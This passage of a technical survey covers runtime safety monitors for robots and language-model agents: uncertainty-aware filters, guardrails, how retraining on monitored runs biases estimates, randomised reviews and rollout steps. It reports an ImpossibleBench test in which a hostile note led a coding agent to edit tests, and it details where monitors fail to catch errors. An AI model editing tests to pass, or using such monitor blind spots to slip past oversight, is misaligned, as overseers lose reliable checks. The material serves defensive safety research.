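*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, presents UNISafe, a method designed to avoid both known failures and unfamiliar states. It starts with a world model trained on recorded runs with labelled failures. The model compresses camera images into a vector z and predicts how each action changes z.

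An ordinary safety filter can learn by practising on such a world model's predictions, but these may be wrong in situations the training data don't cover. In one example, the data never showed a car entering a forbidden area, and the world model predicted that a car driving in would jump to a safe position. That predicted state looked familiar, so a novelty detector that checked only the state would have missed the error. UNISafe therefore measures how uncertain the step itself is, given the current state and the proposed action.

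#### Disagreement about the next state

Several small networks, five in the block-handling tasks, each predict the next z as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The spread represents randomness that the network expects. Differences between the networks indicate missing knowledge. UNISafe separates the two with

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution),

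where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide curve, u is zero.

For two networks predicting a single number, with equal standard deviations σ and means a distance Δ apart, the version of entropy that Seo and colleagues use gives

u = −log[ (1 + exp(−Δ² / 4σ²)) / 2 ].

When the means are 1 apart, u is 0.12 if σ is 1 and 0.67 if σ is 0.25, so the same gap gives a higher u when both networks are confident. The variance of the means, a common measure of disagreement, would be the same in both cases.

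#### The enlarged failure set

Let ℓ(z) be negative in a known failure and positive otherwise, and let ε be the highest acceptable value of u, which Seo and colleagues set by conformal calibration on familiar runs. UNISafe combines the two conditions in

m(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the robot has failed or if the step into z was too uncertain. The value of a state is then

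V(z, u) = min{ m(z, u), max V(z′, u′) over the actions available }.

A negative V means that, according to the model, the robot will eventually fail or take a step the model can't predict, whatever the robot does. Reinforcement learning inside the world model produces both V and a fallback policy that chooses the action with the highest V. Training uses a slightly discounted form of the recursion.

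While the robot runs, the monitor predicts the result of each proposed action. If V for that result is above a small margin, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. Seo and colleagues add a rule: if the fallback's action has a u above ε, the robot halts and asks for human help, because the monitor has no reliable action left.

#### Pulling a block from a stack

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The training data were 3,000 safe and unsafe runs by the same task policy that the filters later supervised. The table shows the results over 1,000 random starts. World-model error is the model's average training loss on the runs, an indirect measure of how unfamiliar those runs were.

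| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden | World-model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% | 59.3 |
| Ordinary filter, known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% | 60.2 |
| Filter trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% | 46.9 |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% | 43.1 |
| UNISafe with plain disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% | 39.1 |

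The ordinary filter prevented about a quarter of the failures, but the world model predicted the filtered runs no better than the unfiltered ones, since the difference of 0.9 is well within the reported variation. So a filter can make an agent safer without bringing it back to familiar states, and the filter's later decisions rest on predictions as unreliable as before. The result doesn't show that the ordinary filter pushed the robot into less familiar states.

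UNISafe reduced both failures and world-model error, though error may have fallen partly because there were fewer collapses, and falling blocks are hard to predict. But UNISafe also overrode five times as many steps as the ordinary filter, and most of the ten-point drop in failures was offset by more unfinished runs rather than more successes.

An ordinary filter can also increase failures. With a policy trained to imitate 200 safe runs, it raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%, while UNISafe lowered the rate to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished. Unfamiliar states do not fully explain the ordinary filter's poor result, because failures rose even as states became more predictable, with world-model error falling from 89.8 to 70.7.

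#### Comparing the detectors

The detector in the last row of the table does not separate randomness from missing knowledge. With it, the robot had slightly fewer failures than with the standard UNISafe, but completed fewer tasks than with no filter. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore helped mainly by avoiding needless interventions.

Seo and colleagues also compared detectors on a simulated car whose training data contained no failures, so a filter could recognise danger only by its unfamiliarity. Because they knew the car's true dynamics, they could check each filter against the correct answer.

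| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| UNISafe's disagreement score | 94.1% | 96.7% |
| Plain disagreement | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| Density of state and action | 92.9% | 76.9% |
| Density of state alone | 77.8% | 64.0% |

Balanced accuracy averages the shares of safe and unsafe states that the filter classifies correctly. Plain disagreement and the density of state and action were almost equally accurate, but their safety rates differed by 17 points, a difference that a test of classification alone would have missed. One likely reason for it is that the fallback also learns from the detector's score, so a few errors along the fallback's route can matter more than many errors elsewhere.

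The threshold mattered too. With UNISafe's own score, the filter classified 5% of unsafe states as safe at the calibrated threshold and 56% when the threshold was 0.3 higher.

The novelty term helps most when the logs contain few failures. In another version of the car task, the training data were 1,000 careful runs plus a varying number of random ones. With no random runs, the ordinary filter's balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, and UNISafe's was 84%. With 500 random runs, both reached 97%.

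#### The Jenga test

Seo and colleagues then used a real robot arm to pull blocks from a Jenga tower. They trained the world model on 720 runs, 90 of which ended in failure. They then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, with a filter in control. The tower collapsed again in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and 8% with UNISafe, even though the researchers had raised the ordinary filter's threshold to make it intervene sooner.

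This is strong evidence that UNISafe can prevent collapses in the setting it was trained for. It is weaker evidence that UNISafe is useful, because a replayed action sequence can't adapt to a correction and the researchers did not measure whether the robot could still extract a block. They showed a person controlling the arm remotely and completing careful moves under UNISafe, but gave no figures for this.

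The blocks always had nearly the same arrangement. Changing the colour of the target block did not disturb the filter, but much larger visual changes made the robot halt. UNISafe also assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state. Its conformal guarantee covers false alarms but not failures.

#### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

The disagreement score fails if all the networks make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' predictions still matched, so UNISafe did not react to the change and the car hit an obstacle.

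Cao and Bansal compare each predicted state with the state the robot then observes. They consider a wider range of possible next states when recent errors are larger, and the monitor acts on the lowest V in that range. In the slippery area, this made the fallback take over early enough to avoid the obstacle. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) also uses observed prediction errors, but to adjust the threshold for switching to the fallback.

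These methods work when small errors precede a serious one, as when a car starts to slide before it reaches an obstacle. They offer less protection when the first wrong prediction is about an irreversible action, such as sending an email.

### Language-model agents

#### ReGuard

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, applied the safety recursion to language-model agents with a guardrail called *ReGuard*. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model to estimate, from a text description of the situation, how close the agent will come to failing if it does its best not to. The same training produces a fallback that suggests a safer action. In the driving task, the text gives the car's position and its distances from obstacles and road edges, and the agent chooses how to steer. The training signal is the distance from a crash in a simulator, so the guardrail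 learns from the consequences of the agent's actions rather than from judgements of the text.

When ReGuard chose every action, the car reached its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A controller with access to the simulator's true state succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-4o, prompted to drive safely but given no extra training, succeeded in 31.7%.

The same guardrail also raised the success rates of three other driving models of different sizes. Pandya and colleagues compared it with a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. The monitor's fallback succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but the combination hardly improved on the unprotected models because the alarms came too late for the fallback to prevent a crash.

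ReGuard tended to overestimate what its fallback could do. Of the proposed actions from which the fallback failed to recover, ReGuard had rated 44% as safe. It did well in a shopping task with a spending limit, but the task had only eight test cases and GPT-4o did equally well.

ReGuard lacks UNISafe's protection against unfamiliar states because its training objective does not measure unfamiliarity. The simulator partly makes up for this by letting the guardrail practise in the states its own actions lead to. If a deployed agent reaches a state unlike any in the simulator, ReGuard still returns a value. Pandya and colleagues also acknowledge that many kinds of agents have no simulator that reliably shows which actions cause harm.

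#### A filter built from logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) comes closer to the count-based recursion. Its method describes each state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write to protected files, and uses logs to estimate where each type of tool call leads. Before looking at the logs, the builder sets a minimum number of uses for every combination of state and action. If a combination falls short, the method assumes its worst possible outcome. The builder has to list the possible outcomes but doesn't need to know their probabilities.

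The upper limit on the risk of harm within k steps is

V(s, k) = max over permitted actions of the highest plausible average of V(s′, k − 1),

where V is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 after a safe stop. The method removes actions from the permitted list until the limit for the starting state is low enough.

Because the formula takes the worst permitted action at every step, the limit holds however the agent responds to a refusal. The builder no longer has to predict whether the agent will give up, retry or look for another route. The limit also holds if the agent's model changes. Baheri and Wei ran the same filter with seven agents, six of them built on language models, and none caused an unsafe outcome in a total of 1,050 episodes. In a file-system test with a hazard absent from the logs, the filter's limit still held, while a method that used the raw estimates wrongly certified the agent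 as safe.

The price is a large demand for data. For an action with n logged uses, the method can move up to

√( ln((2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ) / 2n )

of the probability to the worst outcome, where k is now the number of possible outcomes, R the number of state-action combinations and δ the accepted chance that the limits are wrong. With two outcomes, 100 combinations and δ at 5%, an action that was harmless in all of 1,000 uses still gets a worst-case risk of 6.4%. Bringing that below 1% takes about 41,500 uses.

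The guarantee also depends on the yes-or-no facts capturing everything that affects what a tool call does, and on the list of possible outcomes being complete. It assumes that stopping is always safe, which isn't true halfway through moving a database.

### Training the agent to avoid interruptions

A monitor would have less to do if the agent itself learned to stay where interventions are rare and predictions are reliable. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, tried this with a robot hand while a person stood by to take over. A world model learned to predict the next takeover, and the agent's training favoured actions with a high value of

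predicted reward − predicted chance of ending − 0.4 · predicted chance of takeover − ensemble disagreement.

Across five tasks, the hand succeeded in 122 of 130 unassisted test runs, compared with 93 for a version that learned from takeovers without a world model. On a drawer-opening task, the share of steps under human control near the end of training fell from 11.3% to 1.8%. Success also rose, so the robot had not merely learned to avoid interruptions by doing nothing, unlike the simulated spacecraft, which hovered away from the ground.

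The experiment does not show how much the disagreement penalty contributed, because Yin and colleagues never removed it alone. Learning was slower when they removed the takeover penalty and, in a separate comparison, when they removed the whole world model. Each result comes from one training run with one operator, who knew which method was running. The test objects also stayed within the region that the demonstrations covered.

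A penalty during training may be too weak to replace a filter. Seo and colleagues trained a block-pulling policy with a penalty for disagreement, and it failed in 63% of runs, or 95% with harder blocks. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. A penalty lets the agent accept more uncertainty in exchange for reward, whereas a filter stops any step whose uncertainty is above the limit.

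### The costs of staying in familiar states

Familiar data may contain bad behaviour. In the earlier office example, a monitor that favoured only familiar states would steer the agent towards attaching the customer file, which was common in the logs but often led to failure. Castañeda and colleagues avoid this by requiring safe demonstrations, which must exclude runs that are bound to fail later even if nothing has gone wrong yet. UNISafe uses labelled failures instead. The filter trained only on successful block-pulling runs had more failures than UNISafe, though it also had half as much training data.

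Keeping an agent in familiar states can also block useful new actions. An office agent that finds a safer way to share a report may have to abandon it because no logged agent ever used it. Seo and colleagues had this problem in the car experiments when the car avoided an obstacle by driving out of the camera's view. This was safe but unfamiliar, so they used the car's true position to switch off the novelty penalty there. They could do this because they already knew the area was harmless. A builder can make the same exception for a known case, but not for a useful action that nobody has thought of.

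Some refusals come from the way a monitor represents states. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe state and an unsafe one have the same compressed description, the filter must treat them alike. It then has to refuse some safe actions to stop the unsafe ones. More logs won't solve this unless the builder also changes the description.

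The logs need to cover the fallback too, because a fallback that is rare in them can itself take the agent into unfamiliar states. Even saving a message as a draft and asking the user can do this, since logs of agents that nobody interrupted may contain little about what happens after the user replies. The builder can check coverage by running the recursion with only the fallback's actions allowed once it takes over. If the score is low, the fallback leads to states the logs don't cover well, and the monitor should instead end the run at a safe stopping point or hand it to a person.

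## Collecting data and recalibrating after the monitor is switched on

Once a monitor is live, the logs begin to record how the agent responds to refusals and warnings. But these logs are a poor record of risk, because the monitor determines which actions take effect and therefore which outcomes its builder can observe.

### Outcomes that the monitor hides or changes

If the monitor blocks an email, nobody finds out whether the email would have leaked anything. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes the same gap in lending, where a bank that uses a model to approve loans has data only on the loans it approved. The correct label for a blocked action is "unknown", and guessing the outcome makes things worse. If the builder records every blocked action as harmful, retraining will confirm whatever the monitor already blocks. Recording blocked actions as harmless,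 because no harm followed, will teach the new model that they are safe.

A warning or an undo still leaves an outcome to record, but the intervention has changed that outcome. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish self-negating predictions, as when a hospital predicts a readmission and prevents it, from self-fulfilling ones, as may happen when a hospital predicts a death and withdraws life-saving treatment. A monitor can likewise make a dangerous state look safe in the logs by issuing a warning that stops a leak, or make a safe state look dangerous by ruining a good run with an interruption. In the pass through 100 HotPotQA questions described earlier, the agent failed 46 with the monitor on, including 11 that it had answered correctly without it. Retraining a model on those runs would attribute all 46 failures to the agent.

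Accuracy after launch is also hard to interpret. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients when a model predicts short survival. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy, so they die sooner without it. The model then separates long survivors from short survivors better than before, although using it did harm.

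When a monitor starts intervening on high-risk steps, a falling AUROC may be a sign that the interventions are working. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simplified setting much like this one, with one yes-or-no feature and a treatment that either everyone or no one received before the model was introduced. If no one received it before and the high-risk group does now, a fall in AUROC means that the treatment helped and a rise means that it did harm. They also prove that a model with good calibration both before and after launch has changed no outcomes, which makes it useless for decisions. To find out whether the risk model itself has become less accurate, the builder needs outcomes from steps where the monitor could have intervened but did not.

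### Retraining on monitored runs

A monitor's predictions are performative because acting on them changes the outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of schools that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help those students, wanting the predictions to turn out wrong. The *distribution map* links each model θ to the data D(θ) that results from using it. Retraining on monitored runs fits the new model to data produced under the old one, and switching to the new model changes the data again.

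Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show that updating a clinical risk score after doctors have acted on it can bias the new score. Suppose a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take patients off it. If analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes, the drug looks safer than it is. Doctors who trust the new score may start prescribing it again.

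The same thing can happen to the office agent. Suppose that attaching the customer file causes a leak 30% of the time, and that a check beforehand prevents 90% of those leaks. The risk model learns only how often attachments led to leaks, not whether anyone checked them. If the monitor checks a share g of attachments, the next estimate will be

0.30 · (1 − 0.9 · g).

The table shows the estimate after each retraining under three rules for choosing g. It assumes unlimited data, so none of the changes come from chance.

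| Retrainings so far | g is twice the estimate | g is five times the estimate, up to 100% | Check everything if the estimate is at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 14% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 23% | 26% | 30% |
| 3 | 18% | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 20% | 26% | 30% |

With a fixed threshold, the monitor prevents most leaks, the new model rates attachments as safe, the monitor stops checking them, and the leaks return. Liley and colleagues prove that a smoother response can also make the estimates alternate permanently between two values if it is steep enough. With the gentlest response, the estimates settle at about 19.5%. That is the correct leak rate when the monitor checks attachments 39% of the time, but it is still the wrong estimate of the leak rate without checks.

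Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that retraining converges to such a model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex, and if a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. A fixed threshold violates the last condition because a tiny change in an estimate can switch an intervention on or off.

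Stability and accurate prediction are both poor goals for a safety monitor. A monitor that halted every run could predict with perfect accuracy that none would finish. Liley and colleagues show that the point where retraining settles does not generally minimise bad outcomes.

To recalibrate a risk model, analysts can model the interventions explicitly, or keep data from before the first score and combine them with newer data. But if an old model's predictions no longer match the outcomes, analysts can't easily tell whether the world has changed or the interventions have worked. A *hold-out set*, a random group of cases for which nobody computes the score, avoids this problem because the score doesn't affect its outcomes. However, people in the hold-out set lose whatever benefit the score would have brought them.

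### Randomising the interventions

A monitor can get similar data without leaving whole runs unprotected by randomly choosing at each step whether to intervene. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues developed this method for AI agents in *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026). They decide in advance which steps are eligible, such as every proposed tool call. At each eligible step, they record the proposal and the history so far, then toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, a stronger model reviews the call and can approve it, replace it or suggest a question for the user. Otherwise, the call goes ahead. The run then continues, with a new toss at the next eligible step.

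We can use the data to answer three questions about a review, such as the review of a call that cancels a customer's order. The questions differ in what they assume happens at other steps.

| Effect | What it compares | What happens at other steps |
|---|---|---|
| One review, later reviews random | Reviewing this cancellation or not | Coin tosses continue |
| One review, no later reviews | Reviewing this cancellation or not | No reviews after this step |
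| Gain from a review policy | Reviewing every cancellation or never reviewing anything | The policy applies from the start of the run |

When a fair coin decides which cancellations are reviewed, the difference in average outcome between reviewed and unreviewed cancellations estimates the effect in the first row. Sawarni and colleagues reduce the noise in this estimate by also predicting each run's outcome from its history. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, because the researchers know the probability of review at each toss.

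Their four basic assumptions are fairly mild. The recorded outcomes must be those the assigned interventions would produce, the probability of assigning each intervention must depend only on the recorded history, every choice under study must have some chance of occurring, and one run must not affect another. The last assumption could fail if agents share a database or reviewers get tired.

#### Results on three benchmarks

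On τ-bench Retail, a simulated customer-service job, Sawarni and colleagues collected 2,280 randomised runs for each of two agents. For the GPT-5 nano agent, reviewing cancellations and item changes improved success, but the evidence on payment changes was inconclusive. For the Claude Haiku 5.5 agent, reviewing calls that only read data had almost no effect on average, but reviewing the ones among them that fetched account details helped.

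They also used the GPT-5 nano runs to estimate the gain from nine review policies, then tested each policy directly in 456 new runs. These tests took 4,104 runs in total, not counting those without reviews. Both methods showed a gain for all nine policies, and for eight of them the direct estimate fell inside the 95% interval from the randomised data. This is good evidence that one randomised data set can replace many separate tests, at least on a benchmark of this size.

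ToolSandbox simulates a phone with 33 tools. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to a tool that constructs timestamps raised the score by 6.9 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 12.6. Across all calls involving time and calculations, the gain was 1.8 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 3.8. The timestamp result is worth testing again before anyone relies on it, because the researchers examined 49 groups of calls, and about two or three of the intervals would exclude zero by chance even if reviews had no effect.

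On ImpossibleBench, the intervention was an attack on an agent built on Qwen3.5 Flash. After a failed attempt at a coding problem, the agent received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The hostile note raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when one attempt remained, though the intervals for these two effects overlap. The contrast was clearer between agents passing at least 80% of the tests, for which the note added 5.7 points, and those passing fewer than half, for which it added 0.3. A monitor could use results like these to watch the agent more closely when it is most easily misled.

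#### Ten coin tosses

Testing a whole policy is harder than testing one review. If a fair coin flip determines the choice at each of a run's ten eligible steps, the run has a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of matching a given policy at every step. Only about two of 2,280 such runs would match.

Sawarni and colleagues therefore correct the outcomes of runs that do not match. Let Y be a run's outcome. At each step, let m be 1 if the policy would intervene and 0 if not, let c be 1 if the coin led to an intervention and 0 if not, and let b be the estimated effect of intervening there when the policy governs all later steps. The policy's value is the average over runs of

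Y + Σ (m − c) · b.

The sum adds the effect of each intervention that the policy would have made but the coin flip did not trigger, and subtracts the effect of each one that the coin flip triggered but the policy would not have made. This method uses every run, but b comes from a linear formula. For Retail, the formula uses 24 features of the history, with separate coefficients for four stages of the task. If the form of the formula is wrong, the intervals' guarantee no longer holds. Like a risk model, the formula also returns a number for any history, even one unlike those it was fitted to.

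More runs will match a given policy if the monitor randomises at fewer steps. If only two of the ten steps raise an alarm, and the monitor intervenes with probability 50% at each alarm and never at other steps, then one run in four matches a policy that intervenes at every alarm. Lowering the probability of intervention also produces more runs with no intervention. If the monitor intervenes with probability 10% at each of ten steps, 35% of runs have no intervention, compared with 0.1% when the probability is 50%.

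Intervening at random less often also makes the test more realistic. Sawarni and colleagues average the effect of a single review over histories from the coin-toss experiment, in which about half of the earlier calls had a review. A monitor that intervenes once or twice per run will produce different histories, and the effect may differ there.

### When randomising is too dangerous

Letting a flagged action go ahead can cause harm if the flag is right. How much this adds to the expected loss depends on how close the decision was. With the earlier losses of 200 for a harm and 10 for blocking a harmless action, blocking is better when the risk is above 4.8%. At a risk of 6%, the expected loss is 12 for allowing the action and 9.4 for blocking it, so deciding by a fair coin toss adds only 1.3 compared with always blocking. At a risk of 30%, it adds 26.5.

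If the monitor allowed only 2% of the actions with a 30% risk, the extra cost would fall to about 1 per flagged action. Each allowed action would then stand for 50 flagged ones, so the estimates would be noisy. These calculations also depend on the risk estimate, so an action in an unfamiliar state may look borderline when it isn't. Where a single harm would be unacceptable, the builder should not randomise.

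Randomly refusing a few actions that the monitor rates as harmless is safer than randomly allowing flagged ones. It wastes some time and spoils some work, but lets no flagged action through. The results show what the agent does after a refusal and how often a refusal ruins a good run. They don't show whether the flagged actions were dangerous, and an agent may respond differently to losing a harmless action than to losing one that was central to a bad plan.

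A sandbox can let the agent carry out the flagged actions on fake data with fake recipients. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that if someone knows the distribution map well enough to simulate it, they can retrain as often as they like without affecting the real world. That condition is hard to meet. For example, a simulated mail server can show who would have received a file, but not what the recipient would have done with it.

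Another option is staged review, in which the monitor holds each flagged action, a reviewer judges it, and the system releases the ones that seem safe, starting with those that are reversible. The builder can observe the outcomes of released actions, but these actions are a selected group, like the approved loans. For the rest, the builder has only the reviewer's opinion and should store it separately from observed outcomes. Having two people judge some of the same cases would show how much these opinions vary.

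### Keeping error limits as behaviour changes

A threshold calibrated on one set of runs may be wrong for the next, because changing the monitor changes the agent's behaviour. Three recent methods are designed to keep errors below a limit despite such changes. Researchers have not tested any of them on a runtime monitor for a language-model agent, but each deals with part of the problem.

#### Conformal Policy Control

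Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a reference policy whose average loss is known to be below a chosen limit α. They also have a new policy that should perform better but may be unsafe. Their method mixes the two by capping how much more likely the new policy can make any action. In situation x, the mixed policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to

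min{ π_new(a | x), β · π_safe(a | x) }.

Suppose the safe policy emails a summary 95% of the time and shares a link 5% of the time, while the new policy emails a summary 40% of the time and shares a link 60% of the time. With β at 2, capping each of the new policy's probabilities at twice the safe policy's gives 0.40 for summaries and 0.10 for links. Scaled to add up to one, these become 80% summaries and 20% links. The mixed policy is the same as the safe one when β is very small, and the same as the new one once β reaches 12.

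To choose β, the method estimates the mixed policy's loss by reweighting the logged losses and adding a penalty, as if the next case had the worst possible loss. It starts with a small β and raises it until the estimate exceeds α, then keeps the previous β. Prinster and colleagues search upward to avoid favouring policies whose risks are underestimated.

They prove that the average loss is at most

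α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β depends on any single logged example. With α at 10%, B at 1 and ε at 0.05, the limit is 14.5%. The proof uses exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments approximate them.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic problem that imitates protein design. Over 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules without the method, which kept the share of bad proposals under control while the designs still improved. The best results came with α above 0.6, far too loose for a safety monitor but reasonable when a bad proposal only wastes a test. In another experiment, a model chose its own training examples from three data sets. The method kept constraint violations at the 20% target while the model's prediction error fell, in some cases below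 the error without the constraint.

A monitor's builder could use a strict monitor as the safe policy and a more permissive one as the new policy. The strict monitor would have to allow a few flagged actions at random, since no value of β can raise a probability of zero. The bigger obstacle is that the guarantee assumes a stable distribution of situations, while in a run of many steps, an allowed action changes the situations that follow. Treating each run as a single action would avoid this, but the weights would again be products over many steps and would have the huge variation described earlier.

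#### Limits that hold with high probability

A limit on average loss doesn't rule out a bad deployment. If nine calibrations out of ten lead to a risk of 1% and the tenth leads to 41%, the average still meets a 5% limit.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the probability that the chosen policy's risk exceeds α. The method estimates the risk of every candidate policy and adds the same safety margin to each estimate. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the margin covers the worst underestimate among the candidates. Any candidate whose estimate plus margin is at most α is acceptable, so picking the most attractive one does not undermine the guarantee. If none qualifies, the system uses a fallback policy already known to be safe.

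The guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, so it is weakest just after launch. It also requires a fixed, finite set of candidates and a minimum probability for every action. A language-model agent that can write any command has far too many possible actions to give each one a minimum probability.

In tests on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and safety questions, the method had the lowest risk of any method compared and met its targets in practice. The safety-question test used a fixed series of models, so the data did not affect later behaviour. That test is evidence that the method works when policies change, but not that it works when there is feedback between a monitor and an agent.

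#### Wider margins after each change

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study a car that must keep its distance from a pedestrian who reacts to it. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and stays outside a radius around it. After each round, the researchers measure the radius q that would have been large enough under the current driving policy. The next policy needs a larger one, because the pedestrian may react differently to it. They therefore use

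q + s · (size of the policy change),

where s limits how much the pedestrian's path can change in response to the car's.

In a test with drones, the initial radius was 8 metres, and recalibration alone would have reduced it to about 1.31 metres. The researchers assumed that each metre of change in the radius could shift the other drones' paths by at most 0.6 metres. The new radius r therefore had to satisfy r = 1.31 + 0.6 · (8 − r), which gives 3.82 metres. Later rounds reduced it to about 1 metre.

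The car test shows why the extra margin matters. The researchers wanted at least 90% of the pedestrian's paths to stay within the predicted region. When they recalibrated without the margin, the share fell almost to zero in the early rounds, probably because a car that keeps far away hardly disturbs the pedestrian, so the measured radius is too small for a car that comes closer. The builder of a strict monitor can make the same mistake, because the few failures that occur under it seem to justify a looser threshold. The drone test is less informative, since none of the methods resulted in collisions.

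#### What each method assumes about coverage

| Method | What it limits | Starting point | Assumption about coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prinster and colleagues | Average loss | A policy whose average loss is within the limit | Earlier policies gave some probability to every action the new one may take |
| Guo and colleagues | Probability that the chosen policy is too risky, after many rounds | A fallback known to be safe | Every policy gives every action at least a minimum probability |
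| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | Probability of an unsafe run in each round | A radius large enough for the first policy | None about shared actions, but reactions change at most in proportion to the policy |

Only the last method can handle actions missing from the logs, and it does so by assuming that the response is smooth. This assumption is reasonable for a pedestrian and a car but doubtful for a language-model agent, which may abandon its plan because of one word in a refusal. For such an agent, it is better to make small changes to the monitor and collect new data after each one.

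### A rollout procedure

The following order puts the cheap and safe measurements first. It assumes that existing safeguards, such as access controls, stay in place throughout.

1. **Run the monitor silently.** It scores every action of the live agent but never intervenes. This shows how often it would raise an alarm on current tasks, and the outcomes are free of its influence. Log each proposed action, the action that took effect, the risk estimate, the novelty score and the outcome. Like replaying old logs, silent running can't show what happens after a refusal.

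2. **Start a pilot where harm is limited.** Use a sandbox or tasks with reversible actions. Assign runs at random to three groups: monitor off, monitor on, and monitor on for its first intervention only. In the "off" group, record where the first intervention would have come. Log the probability of every random choice. A pilot of about 50 tasks can reveal a monitor that ruins many good runs, but not much more.

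3. **Compare novelty and outcomes from the first alarm onwards.** Up to that point the groups are alike on average, so later differences between them come from the interventions or from chance. Compare the share of later steps that the novelty detector flags, using a version that ignores the refusal itself. Then compare failures. If 30% of flagged runs fail without the monitor, about 290 flagged runs per group give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%. Detecting a fall from 3% to 2% takes about 3,800. The group with only one intervention provides the cleanest test of the risk model, because nothing further interferes with the outcomes it predicts.

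4. **Label the new states.** Review a random sample of the unfamiliar steps, including those with low risk estimates, since a sample of alarms alone would miss the hazards that the monitor overlooked. Keep observed outcomes, reviewers' opinions and unknown outcomes apart.

5. **Recalibrate.** Estimate the risk without intervention from steps where the monitor stayed silent, and weight them by how likely it was to do so. Estimate the risk after an intervention separately. Set the new threshold on runs that played no part in fitting either estimate. Because the new threshold will change the agent's behaviour again, check it on fresh runs before relying on it.

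6. **Widen use gradually.** Add more tasks of the same kind before adding new tools or new kinds of task, and change one thing at a time. Where a missed intervention would do little damage, keep a small random group with the monitor off, so that later retraining still has unaffected outcomes to learn from.

7. **Decide beforehand when to turn back.** Suppose the expected failure rate is 1%, and the rule is to turn back if at least four of the first 100 runs fail. If the expectation is right, there is only a 2% chance of turning back needlessly. If the true rate is 5%, there is a 74% chance of catching it. Set similar limits for the share of unfamiliar steps, the number of interventions per run and the length of the review queue. A single severe harm should be enough on its own. Turning back means restoring the last version of the monitor that had calibration data of its own, after letting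 any run that is dangerous to interrupt reach a safe stopping point.
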